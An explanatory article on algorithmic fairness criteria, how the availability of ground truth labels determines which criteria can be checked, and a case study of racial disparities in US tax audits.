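# How the availability of ground truth labels limits the choice of algorithmic fairness criteria

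## What are ground truth and a fairness criterion?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of research, mostly in computer science and statistics, on whether automated decisions treat different groups of people equitably. Typical decisions are who gets a loan, who gets a job interview and which patients a hospital examines further. Researchers have turned several everyday ideas of fair treatment into equations called fairness criteria. Each criterion requires a particular number, such as the share of applicants a bank approves, to be the same in every group. Most criteria compare the decisions with the ground truth, which is what was true of each person, such as whether an applicant would have repaid. If nobody has a reliable record of the ground truth, a system can pass or fail these criteria for the wrong reasons, so the choice of criterion depends partly on what the records contain.

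### Scores, thresholds and groups

A classifier is a rule that uses what a decision-maker knows about a person to guess something the decision-maker does not know. Many classifiers compute a single number, the score, and compare it with a cut-off, the threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, uses the body mass index as an example. The index, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, is a score. A doctor who regards everybody above 30 as at risk of diabetes has turned it into a classifier, though probably not a very accurate one. Credit scores work the same way. If R is the score and t the threshold, the prediction Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is 1 when R is greater than t and 0 otherwise.

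Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Barocas and colleagues suppose, for example, that a bad loan costs a lender six times what a good loan earns. If such a lender's score is the probability p that the applicant will repay, the lender breaks even where p = 6(1 − p), which is at 6/7, and loses money on average by lending to anyone whose chance of repaying is below about 86%. If a bad loan cost only as much as a good loan earns, the threshold would fall to one half, and many applicants would get a different decision with the same score.

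A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which the law, or an organisation's own policy, forbids discrimination. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Removing the characteristic from a classifier's inputs is a poor safeguard, because other inputs carry much of the same information. A Stanford course chapter, *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, illustrates this with 5,000 simulated people and a variable that represents postcode in a segregated city. The two groups' average predictions differed by 10.5 percentage points when the model's inputs included group membership, and by 14.7 points when its only input was the postcode-like variable. The second model also lacked a direct measure of ability to repay, so the comparison does not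 isolate the effect of hiding the group, but hiding it plainly did not close the gap. Fairness criteria therefore apply to a system's outputs, and checking them requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

### The true outcome and the recorded label

The true outcome, Y, is what the system is meant to predict or detect. For a loan, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Y = 0 if not. The prediction, Ŷ, is the classifier's guess at Y. In what follows, the lender acts on every prediction, so Ŷ = 1 also means the loan is approved.

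The recorded label is the value stored in the data as the outcome, and it may differ from Y. Barocas and colleagues use 2003 data on American credit scores, published by the Federal Reserve, in which the label marks people who had fallen at least 90 days behind on an account, or had acquired a public record item or a new collection-agency account. This label is a reasonable sign of trouble with debt, but it doesn't record whether a given person would have repaid a given loan.

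The phrase "ground truth" can mean either the true outcome or the recorded label, which causes confusion. *Machine learning fairness notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020), a survey of fairness criteria, uses it only for the true outcome as observed, not for an outcome that a person decided. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022), an international standard, defines it more loosely as the value of the target variable for a labelled item of data. This value need not match the real world, according to a note to the entry. Every labelled dataset therefore has a ground truth in the standard's sense of a recorded label, but many have none in the survey's sense of a true outcome.

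### A lending example

Suppose a lender has 200 loan applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and an all-knowing observer can tell which of them would repay. In group A, 50 would repay, and the lender approves 40 of them and 10 of the 50 who would not. In group B, only 20 would repay, and the lender approves 16 of them and 16 of the 80 who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
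| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 10 | 4 |
| Would not repay, approved (false positives) | 10 | 16 |
| Would not repay, refused (true negatives) | 40 | 64 |
| Base rate: share of all applicants who would repay | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Selection rate: share of all applicants approved | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |
| True positive rate: share approved among those who would repay | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
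| False positive rate: share approved among those who would not repay | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Precision: share who would repay among those approved | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |

Readers new to these rates most often confuse the true positive rate with precision. Both start with the number of true positives, but the true positive rate divides it by the number of people who would repay, while precision divides it by the number who got a loan. In group B, 16 of the 20 people who would repay got a loan, so the true positive rate is 80%. The group received 32 loans in total, so precision is 16 out of 32, or 50%.

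"Positive" here means the good result, repayment or approval. Analysts who predict default often code default as positive instead, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative, so it helps to check the coding before interpreting a published error rate.

No real lender could fill in this table, because a lender sees the true outcome only for the applicants it accepts (*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, 2026).

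### Three families of criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria. Barocas and colleagues argue that there are essentially three, and that most of the rest are variants or relaxations of these. In the formulas below, G is the group, and P(… | …) is the probability of what comes before the bar among the people who meet the conditions after it.

**Independence**, or demographic parity, requires equal selection rates:

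P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The lender fails, with approval rates of 50% and 32%. How large the failure looks depends on whether the rates are compared by difference (18 percentage points) or by ratio (0.64), and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that even this choice, which seems innocent, can matter. The formula doesn't use the true outcome Y. The teaching text *Group Fairness Metrics* points out that a classifier that never made a mistake would therefore fail whenever base rates differ. Here it would approve 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, and the gap would grow from 18 points to 30.

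**Separation**, or equalised odds, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The lender passes because, in both groups, it approves 80% of applicants who would repay (y = 1) and 20% of those who would not (y = 0). In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed this criterion, which they called equalised odds, partly because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. Equalised odds allows decisions to vary with the group only to the extent that the true outcome does. A perfect classifier always passes, since it approves everybody who would repay and nobody else.

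The same paper contains a weaker version, **equal opportunity**, which keeps only the line for y = 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Hardt and colleagues explain equal opportunity with loans. People who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to, but the criterion places no condition on people who would default, so false positives don't affect it. If the lender approved all 80 people in group B who would not repay, equal opportunity would still hold, with 80% of those who would repay approved in each group. Separation would fail, because the false positive rates would be 20% in group A and 100% in group B. Whether that is a flaw depends on whose interests are at stake. Makhlouf and colleagues discuss the equivalent case in hiring, where an employer cares a lot about not hiring unqualified people, while someone whose only concern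 is that qualified men and women get the same chance may not mind which group the bad hires come from.

**Sufficiency** reverses the roles of outcome and prediction. It requires that the same decision mean the same chance of a positive outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = d, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = d, G = B), for d = 1 and for d = 0

Among the people the lender approved, 80% would repay in group A and 50% in group B. Among those it refused, 10 of 50 would have repaid in group A (20%) and 4 of 68 in group B (about 6%). The lender fails on both counts. The half of the requirement that concerns approvals, equal precision, is **predictive parity**:

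P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

It may seem odd that a lender whose error rates are identical in the two groups can be so much less precise in one of them. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the error rates. If TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and p is the group's base rate, then

precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

For group A this gives 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. For group B it gives 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16), or 50%. A smaller share of group B would repay, so the same error rates leave a larger share of bad loans among its approvals. Except in special cases such as equal base rates, the lender cannot adjust its rule to satisfy every criterion at once. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* also cites this general result.

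Separation and sufficiency correspond to questions that different people would ask. An applicant who knows she would repay a loan wants to know her chance of approval, so the true positive rate is the relevant number for her. A loan officer who wants to know how many approved loans will default needs precision. The second kind of question has the longer history. In the 1960s, the psychologist T. Anne Cleary judged college entrance tests by whether a student's group still helped predict grades once the test score was known. Barocas and colleagues identify her condition, that the group should not help, as a consequence of sufficiency.

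Cleary was dealing with scores, and sufficiency has a version for them too. **Calibration** requires that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B), for every score r

Two people rarely have exactly the same score when scores have many decimals, so analysts sort scores into bins and compare the bins, as Makhlouf and colleagues note. Some authors also require the outcome rate at each score to equal the score itself, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay. Barocas and colleagues show that this requirement adds little, because relabelling the scores of any system that meets the weaker condition makes it meet the stronger one.

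A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity for the decisions based on it. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, the only scores above that are 0.9 and 0.6, and in both groups each score equals the repayment rate of the people who have it. Group A has 30 people at 0.9 and 10 at 0.6, so 27 + 6 = 33 of its 40 approved applicants repay, or 82.5%. Group B has 10 people at 0.9 and 30 at 0.6, so 9 + 18 = 27 of its 40 repay, or 67.5%. Precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, differs by 15 points because more of group B's approved applicants have the lower score. The claim in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that a calibrated score gives predictive parity at every threshold is therefore mistaken.

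### Where the true outcome comes from

The lending table assumed an observer who knew every applicant's true outcome, but real projects have to find a source for Y. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for Fairlearn, a software toolkit that computes these criteria, warns that equalised odds assumes Y is a good measurement of what it is meant to represent, and that this assumption may not hold.

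How well it holds depends on the kind of fact. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021), a practical guide with a decision tree for matching criteria to situations, distinguishes three cases.

- **The outcome is observed.** A doctor takes a biopsy of a tumour, a laboratory examines the tissue, and the result settles whether the tumour is benign or malignant. A classifier that reads scans can then face comparison with the laboratory's findings.
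- **Nothing measures the outcome directly, but people can establish it by diligent annotation**, that is, by inspecting each case and assigning a label. Their example is a collection of animal pictures. No instrument reads off the species, but a person who looks carefully can usually say which animal a picture shows, and there is a fact for that person to get right or wrong.
- **The outcome does not exist, and the labels are only human judgements.** Somebody who writes descriptions of photographs, so that software can learn to do the same, has to choose which objects to mention and in what words. Two people may describe one street scene quite differently without either having made an error.

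A data file looks much the same in all three cases. It has a label column with an entry in every row, and software will compute a true positive rate from that column whether the entries came from a laboratory or reflect the tastes of five annotators.

Whether ground truth is available depends largely on how the designers define the outcome, so the subject area alone doesn't settle it. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of college admissions. If the outcome is whether the college admitted the applicant, the label is a human decision and there is no ground truth. If the outcome is whether the applicant eventually graduates with high marks, the college can observe it after some years.

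## Which fairness criteria need the true outcome, and for which people?

A lender that cannot see every applicant's true outcome can still check certain fairness criteria. Some need no outcomes, one needs only the outcomes of people who got a loan, and others depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid. The table sorts the criteria by the data needed to check them. All of them require the decisions or scores, and all except individual fairness also require each person's group.

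| Criterion | Whose true outcome it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Nobody's | Nothing |
| Conditional parity | Nobody's | Explaining variables accepted as legitimate |
| Predictive parity | People given the positive decision | Nothing |
| Equal opportunity | Everyone whose true outcome is positive, including those turned down | Nothing |
| Separation (equalised odds) | Everyone | Nothing |
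| Sufficiency for decisions | Everyone | Nothing |
| Calibration | People at every score, whatever the decision | Nothing |
| Individual fairness | Nobody's | A measure of how similar any two people are |
| Counterfactual fairness | Nobody's | A causal model of how group membership affects everything else |

The lending example explains the middle rows. Predictive parity compares the share of approved loans that were repaid, 40 out of 50 in group A and 16 out of 32 in group B, so it doesn't need the outcomes of refused applicants. The true positive rate in group A is also 40 out of 50, but these 50 are the 40 people who repaid their loans and 10 who were refused but would have repaid. Finding those 10 requires establishing the outcomes of all 50 refused applicants in the group, which also shows who would have defaulted. In a full check of the population, equal opportunity therefore requires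 almost as much labelling as equalised odds.

A separate list of people whose true outcome is positive can save a lot of testing. A hospital with a cancer registry could work out what share of cancer patients a scan-reading classifier had flagged, without testing any healthy people. This only works if the patients the classifier missed are as likely to be in the registry as those it flagged.

"Everyone" in the table means the whole population, but a random sample of it is enough. The sample has to be large because some criteria use only the people with a certain outcome. Group B's selection rate is calculated from 100 applicants, but its true positive rate is calculated from only the 20 who would repay, so one more approval among those 20 moves the rate by five percentage points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* addresses this with a test that adapts to the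 size of the group and identifies the smallest disparity detectable in a group of that size.

### Criteria that put other knowledge in place of the outcome

**Conditional parity** requires equal selection rates among people who are alike in some respect that counts as a legitimate reason for different treatment. If E stands for these explaining variables, then

P(Ŷ = 1 | E = e, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | E = e, G = B), for every value e

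The best-known illustration is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in the autumn of 1973, which *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) uses to show how averages can mislead. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. But in most of the departments the paper plots, women had the higher acceptance rate. They had applied more often to departments that accepted few people of either sex. Berkeley still strictly fails conditional parity, since men's and women's acceptance rates were not equal in every department, but the failure no longer looks like a general preference for men.

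That calculation can be done without knowing which applicants would have made good students, but it depends on agreement that the choice of department is an acceptable explanation, which data cannot supply. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of explaining variables as a value judgement and warn that a variable closely tied to the protected characteristic may hide the disparity under investigation. Makhlouf and colleagues add that a decision-maker could choose variables to pass the fairness test, and recommend leaving the choice to subject or legal experts.

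**Individual fairness** drops the comparison of groups and requires similar people to get similar decisions. Let d(i, j) be the distance between persons i and j, and let D be the distance between the chances that the system gives them. The criterion is

D(M(i), M(j)) ≤ d(i, j), for every pair i and j

where M(i) is the set of probabilities with which person i receives each possible decision. Makhlouf and colleagues build an example in which the distance between two job applicants depends only on education and experience. One woman and one man match on both, so the distance between them is zero and the system must give them the same chance of being hired. It gives her 0.4 and him 0.7, which is a violation.

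Individual fairness doesn't need the true outcome, but it needs a distance d between people, which is also unknown and hard to choose. For example, it isn't clear how far apart a bachelor's degree and a master's degree are if both applicants have a year of experience. Buyl and De Bie argue that anyone who had an unbiased test of similarity could use it to build an unbiased classifier directly, so finding the test is as hard as the original problem.

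**Counterfactual fairness** requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if that person had belonged to the other group. For somebody in group A with features x,

P(Ŷ(G←A) = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ(G←B) = 1 | X = x, G = A)

where Ŷ(G←B) is the prediction this person would have received as a member of group B. Calculating it takes a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. In an appendix, Makhlouf and colleagues work through a small one, in which gender is 1 for men and 0 for women:

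experience = 0.1 × gender + 0.9 × seriousness

hiring score = 0.7 × experience + 0.3 × diligence

John has an experience of 0.6 and a score of 0.55. Solving the equations backwards gives his two unobserved traits, a seriousness of about 0.56 and a diligence of about 0.43. If his gender is changed to 0 (female) and both traits stay the same, running the equations forwards gives an experience of 0.50 and a score of 0.48. John would have scored 0.07 lower as a woman, so the system violates counterfactual fairness.

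*I think this is fair* (2025) uses the name "counterfactual fairness" for a looser test, which changes certain features of a person and leaves all the others as they were. The paper studied how people without technical training choose fairness measures. Of the 128 choices its 26 participants made, 31 were for counterfactual fairness, more than for any other measure. For John, the looser test would change his gender and keep his experience at 0.6, so his score would stay at 0.55 and the system would pass. This test is much easier to run because it takes only a second query to the system, but it misses any effect of gender that passes through experience.

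The causal version detects this effect only if the equations are correct. Here Makhlouf and colleagues assumed the coefficients. They acknowledge that in practice the criterion requires a full causal model, including the distribution of unmeasured traits.

### Using the outcome without conditioning on it

Separation and sufficiency both need accurate labels for the true outcome, Y. Separation conditions on Y, while sufficiency conditions on the prediction. Both are calculated using Y, so a wrong label can make either measurement inaccurate.

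Suppose that the lender's records wrongly list 15 of the 40 good borrowers in group A as defaulters, and that everything else is correct.

| | True value, group A | Recorded value, group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 25/35 = 71% | 80% |
| Precision | 40/50 = 80% | 25/50 = 50% | 50% |

On the recorded data, the lender appears to pass predictive parity and fail equal opportunity, when the reverse is true. Only the selection rates are unaffected. Buyl and De Bie therefore urge caution with every measure that depends on ground truth, including accuracy.

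### The Fairness Compass

Ruf and Detyniecki call their decision tree the Fairness Compass and also offer it as an interactive tool. The user answers questions until one criterion remains. The tool can store the reasons for each answer so that the people affected can see why the user chose that criterion.

1. **Policy.** Does a law or an internal policy aim to raise the share of a disadvantaged group? If so, only independence and its variants remain. The user then decides between equal numbers and equal proportions. With ten female and two male applicants, inviting two of each gives equal numbers, while inviting five women and one man gives equal proportions.
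2. **Base rates.** Should the criterion reflect differences in base rates between the groups? A diagnostic system should, since about 99% of breast cancers occur in women. A college may decide otherwise if it attributes a gap in exam results to unequal schooling, and this leads back to independence.
3. **Ground truth.** Is a reliable record of the true outcome available, or can careful annotators produce one? If neither, Ruf and Detyniecki advise against criteria that rely on the true outcome, "as is the case for the separation principle", and in favour of independence.
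4. **Explaining variables.** Does something legitimate account for part of the gap, such as working hours in a salary prediction? This points to conditional parity.
5. **Label bias.** If the labels are human judgements, can the user correct their bias? If the correction fails, the advice is the same as for missing ground truth.
6. **Precision or recall.** Recall is another name for the true positive rate. Where a positive prediction harms people, as in a fraud investigation, precision usually matters more for fairness, and the user goes on to sufficiency. Where it helps them, as with a loan, recall usually matters more, which leads to separation.
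7. **Output.** Does the system produce a score or a yes-or-no decision?
8. **Errors.** Do both kinds of error matter, or mainly one? Someone who shows a job advertisement to men and women may tolerate unequal rates of showing it to unqualified people, as long as qualified people see it equally often.

The advice on ground truth mentions separation but not sufficiency. Predictive parity is also unsafe with bad labels, as the 15 wrong records above show, but a reader who remembers only that sentence might think otherwise. The order of the questions gives some protection, because users who follow the whole sequence choose between precision and recall, and so can reach sufficiency, only after concluding that some reliable ground truth exists.

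The order also causes a different difficulty earlier on, because the user has to take a position on base rates, which are calculated from the true outcome, before considering whether anyone knows that outcome. Ruf and Detyniecki partly avoid this circularity by treating the position as a matter of worldview. Some people take recorded differences at face value, while others presume that groups are equal and blame the data for any gap. When the labels are poor, the records can't show which of them is right.

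### The decision diagram

Makhlouf and colleagues first published their guide in 2020 and later revised it. It covers more criteria than the Compass, including individual and causal ones, and gives more kinds of advice. At different points in its diagram, the guide recommends a criterion, warns against one, or rules one out. A criterion that the diagram doesn't recommend is still acceptable if there is no warning against it along the user's path.

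The path through the diagram starts with the law. If the complaint is that a decision-maker used the protected characteristic, directly or indirectly, the diagram leads to causal criteria. If the complaint is about unequal results, the user next considers whether group averages might hide unfairness. This can happen when a combination of characteristics, such as race and sex, puts people at a disadvantage, or when a decision-maker manipulates the averages by selecting carefully from one group and at random from the other. In those cases, Makhlouf and colleagues recommend individual fairness, provided that the measurements are sound. If a regulation or standard requires balanced selection, they recommend independence.

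The path branches on the outcome only at this point, when the user checks whether ground truth is available or the recorded label is otherwise reliable, and whether historical or measurement bias is likely. If the label is unreliable, Makhlouf and colleagues warn against every group criterion that uses it, including separation and sufficiency. They also warn against individual fairness, even though its formula contains no outcome. The process that distorted the labels may also have distorted the features, and a similarity measure built on bad features will be wrong. This leaves independence, or conditional parity where legitimate explanatory variables exist.

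When the true outcome is available, the warning applies to independence instead, because equal selection rates often conflict with real differences in base rates. The Compass does not warn against independence just because labels are good, and its users can still reach it through policy or their view of base rates. Being able to calculate independence does not show that it is the right fallback when labels are bad. With good labels, the remaining questions in the diagram are whether precision or recall matters more, whether the decision threshold is fixed, and which type of error is worse.

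Both guides lead the user to one of two branches, depending on whether ground truth is available. The Compass allows for annotation and attempts at correction, and Makhlouf and colleagues accept a reliable label in place of an observed outcome, but neither guide has a branch for ground truth that is available for some people and missing for others.

The criteria recommended for lending vary. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest equal recall, so that creditworthy applicants have the same chance of a loan in each group. Makhlouf and colleagues agree in their general discussion, where they say that lending to as many deserving applicants as possible contributes more to fairness than making sure each borrower deserves the loan. Elsewhere they suggest calibration for loan scores, because lenders move their thresholds with the economy. But in their example for the diagram, they recommend predictive parity,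 because lenders never learn whether refused applicants would have repaid. To reach that recommendation, the user must answer that precision matters more than recall, which contradicts their general discussion of loans.

Their practical point is sound, since predictive parity is the only one of the three criteria that a lender can check in full from its own borrowers. But predictive parity measures something different from equal opportunity. The lender in the example passes equal opportunity and fails predictive parity with the same decisions.

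Makhlouf and colleagues also count ground truth as available for stop-and-frisk, a New York police practice of stopping and searching people in the street, because a search shows whether someone is carrying anything illegal. They consider equalised odds well suited to this case. But a search reveals this only about the people searched, and equalised odds would also require knowing whether everyone else was carrying anything illegal.

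### Have later guides refined the rule?

*Explaining how your AI system is fair* (2021), a companion paper to the Compass, listed ground truth and label bias among the points that divide fairness criteria, and predicted that robust, practical guides to choosing between them would arrive soon. Souverain and Égré (2024) come closest to a sharper rule in *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, where they distinguish labels that record a fact from labels that record a judgement. For factual labels such as "earns over $50,000", they prefer equalised odds. "Good risk", a label in a widely used German credit dataset, is somebody's evaluation and may already contain a bias against women, which is a reason to consider demographic parity.

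Their income example, which uses American census data from 1994, is a good argument for using factual labels. In their test sample, 15% of people aged 17 to 29 earned over $50,000, against 65% of those aged 29 to 37. After correction, their model predicted high income for 16% of the younger group and 59% of the older one. Among people who really had a high income, it correctly identified 89% of the younger group and 88% of the older one. Equalising the overall percentages would have meant labelling many young people as high earners when they weren't, and some of them might default if a bank lent to them on that basis. Souverain and Égré concede that a low base rate may itself reflect injustice, which accurate predictions would leave in place. Their rule is clearer than "available or not", but it is also framed as a choice between separation and independence, and they leave calibration to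 an appendix.

Official advice on choosing a criterion has been easy to find since 2025. The AI Verify Foundation in Singapore publishes a decision tree for choosing among more than 20 fairness measures. The Digital Transformation Agency's *5. Fairness* tells Australian government bodies to choose measures that match the definition of fairness they have adopted. Grazioso and colleagues (November 2026) also start from the criterion and then look for a measure that fits it. They consider separation and sufficiency more relevant than independence in medicine, because the prevalence of a disease can differ between the sexes. None of these three sources adds a new rule about labels.

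Research on narrower problems has gone further. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) estimates differences between groups in accuracy, true positive rates and calibration when outcomes are known for only some people. Semi-supervised inference combines data on these people with data on a larger set whose outcomes are unknown. An auditor with only some labels has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, and a yes-or-no branch on whether labels are available leaves out that decision.

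In 2026, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* addressed a different gap, in which nobody sees the outcomes of people who are turned down. It fills in those outcomes with a model's predictions, and warns that some will be wrong and that they can amplify bias. A patient who never had a biopsy could still have one, but a lender can never check a prediction of how a refused applicant would have handled a loan.

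## When is the true outcome really observed?

Separation and equal opportunity need the true outcomes of people the system turned down as well as those it selected. A set of records can supply them only if it meets three conditions:

1. The records cover everyone, or a random sample of everyone, whatever the system decided about them.
2. They measure the outcome that the fairness question is about.
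3. The decision did not change the outcome.

The table applies these conditions to four outcomes that people often treat as ground truth.

| Outcome | Covers everyone or a random sample? | Measures what is meant? | Unchanged by the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy result | Only if doctors also test people whose scans looked healthy | Largely, though pathologists sometimes disagree | Yes |
| Face matched to a known identity | Yes, within a test set | Yes, if the identity files are right | Yes |
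| Loan repayment | No, only borrowers | Depends on the definition of default | No |
| Police search | No, only people searched | Largely, though a search can miss things | Yes, at the moment of the search |

A tumour is benign or malignant before anyone reads the scan, and a biopsy usually shows correctly which it is. But doctors normally order a biopsy because something looked suspicious, so they have few biopsy results for the scans that a classifier would clear, and those results are needed to find its false negatives.

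The true outcome is easier to observe in face recognition, provided testers use photographs of people whose identity is on file, because each pair of pictures either shows the same person or doesn't. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend comparing false positive rates between ethnic groups when police run such software on security footage, since a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. Testers can calculate those rates from stored photographs, but the results apply to security footage only if the images are of similar quality.

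With loans, the decision can change the outcome. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that an exorbitant interest rate can drive a borrower into default, which then seems to confirm that the borrower was a bad risk. Child protection has the opposite problem, because intervening can make a correct prediction look wrong. If a model predicts that a child will come to harm within two years and social workers prevent it, the records will show a false positive.

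Police searches reveal whether someone was carrying something illegal only if that person was searched. Suppose police search 100 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups and find something illegal on 20 of them in each group. Precision is 20% in both. If 20 of the 900 unsearched people in group A were also carrying something illegal, the true positive rate for that group is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If 180 of the 900 unsearched people in group B were, the rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The search records for the two groups would be identical despite this difference.

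Random searches would provide the missing numbers, but they would seriously infringe on people's liberty. Tax authorities can do something comparable with much less intrusion because they already have everybody's tax return.

### Random tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits only a small share of individual tax returns. It selects nearly all of those it audits because it suspects an error, so the results don't represent returns in general. About 2% of the audited returns for 2014 came instead from the National Research Program, which draws a random sample of taxpayers and checks each return almost line by line. The program samples some kinds of taxpayer more heavily than others, and analysts correct for this with weights.

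*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combines 71,878 of these random audits, from 2010 to 2014, with about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,627 ordinary audits of those returns. The random audits nearly meet all three conditions. They cover a random sample, they examine the whole return, and they take place after the taxpayer has filed, so they cannot change what the return left out. They still miss some unreported income, but mostly among the richest taxpayers, and the study's main findings concern people on low incomes.

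An ordinary audit is a much worse source of labels. The IRS conducts about 70% of audits by mail and generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer doesn't respond in time. According to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the IRS counts these cases as audits that changed the tax due. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are more likely not to reply. An unanswered letter can therefore look like a confirmed error, and this happens more often to Black taxpayers.

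### Estimating audit rates without knowing anyone's race

The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from a first name F, a surname S and a neighbourhood N. By Bayes' rule, if the three clues are independent of each other among people of the same race,

P(Black | F, S, N) = P(F | Black) × P(S | Black) × P(N | Black) × P(Black) / P(F, S, N)

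The terms came from mortgage applications, which link first names to race, and from census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is probably false. They checked the results against the race that about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers had reported in voter registration records, and the probabilities were reasonably accurate.

They then calculated the audit gap in two ways. One method splits each taxpayer between the groups. Someone with a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one, so that

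audit rate of Black taxpayers = Σ bᵢaᵢ / Σ bᵢ

where bᵢ is the probability that taxpayer i is Black, and aᵢ is 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if not. This understates the gap if, among people with the same bᵢ, the Black taxpayers face more audits. The other method fits a straight line to audit rates as bᵢ rises from 0 to 1 and takes its slope as the gap. This overstates the gap if people with a higher bᵢ face more audits whatever their actual race. Both patterns appeared in the North Carolina data, so the two estimates serve as bounds, with the true gap somewhere between them.

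The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The lower estimate is that it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The upper estimate of the gap is 1.34 points. Most of the difference arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. The gap was 1.96 to 2.90 points among these claimants and 0.10 to 0.18 points among all other taxpayers.

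### What the random sample made it possible to compare

Unequal audit rates violate independence, but they might only reflect differences in how much tax people under-report. To find out, Elzayn and colleagues needed to compare audit rates for Black and non-Black taxpayers who had under-reported by the same amount, which is similar to testing for separation.

The random audits could not supply this directly. The IRS selects only about 1.45% of claimants for ordinary audits, so a random sample of 10,000 claimants would contain only about 145 of the people it would have picked. The study instead used Bayes' rule to combine the two kinds of audit:

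P(audited | k, group) = P(k | audited, group) × P(audited | group) / P(k | group)

where k is the amount of tax under-reported. Ordinary audits give the amounts found among audited people, but only random audits can show how common each amount is in the whole group, which is the bottom term.

The researchers sorted claimants into eleven bins, one for people who had under-reported by less than a dollar and ten for increasing amounts above that. Black claimants had a higher estimated audit rate in every bin. In the lowest bin, this is close to a gap in false positive rates, because these people had nothing to correct. Unanswered letters complicate the result, since a compliant person who doesn't reply may appear in a higher bin. If this happens more often to Black taxpayers, it overstates the gap among people who really under-reported and understates it among those who didn't.

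The random audits also allowed a direct check of an IRS prediction, a flag for returns that seem to claim an ineligible child. Among claimants whose children were eligible, the IRS had flagged 5% of Black taxpayers and 3% of others. Among those who had claimed an ineligible child, it had flagged 24% of Black taxpayers and 16% of others. The flag violates equalised odds because the rates differ in both cases, and both differences lead to more audits of Black taxpayers.

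One likely reason is missing data. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and the father's details were missing for 54% of Black claimants and 37% of others. Mothers' details were missing at almost the same rate in both groups.

The researchers used the random sample to simulate other ways of choosing which claimants to audit. Each rule in the table selects 1.45% of claimants. The table's percentages are calculated with the method that splits taxpayers between the groups.

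| Who gets an audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| People who under-reported the most tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| People a model predicts under-reported the most tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| People who overclaimed the most in credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| People a model predicts overclaimed the most in credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

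The direction of the gap depends on which kind of error the IRS looks for. Wrongly claimed children are more common on Black taxpayers' returns, and they lead to large overclaims of credits. The largest amounts of unpaid tax usually come from undeclared business income, mostly on the returns of people who aren't Black. The same careful audits measure both outcomes accurately, so even perfect labels could not determine which one the IRS should pursue.

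Audits of claimants with substantial business income also cost the IRS more, about $370 on average compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax found in these audits would far exceed the extra cost, but a tax authority with a fixed staff would have to audit fewer people to do them.

### What the IRS did next

The IRS (2023) wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that its own research had validated the study's general findings. It promised far fewer postal audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit and similar credits. It had also changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and was starting trials of two new ways to choose returns to audit. GAO then made six recommendations, and the IRS accepted them all. One was to exclude cases that ended because of a missing or inadequate reply when calculating the success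 rate of audits.

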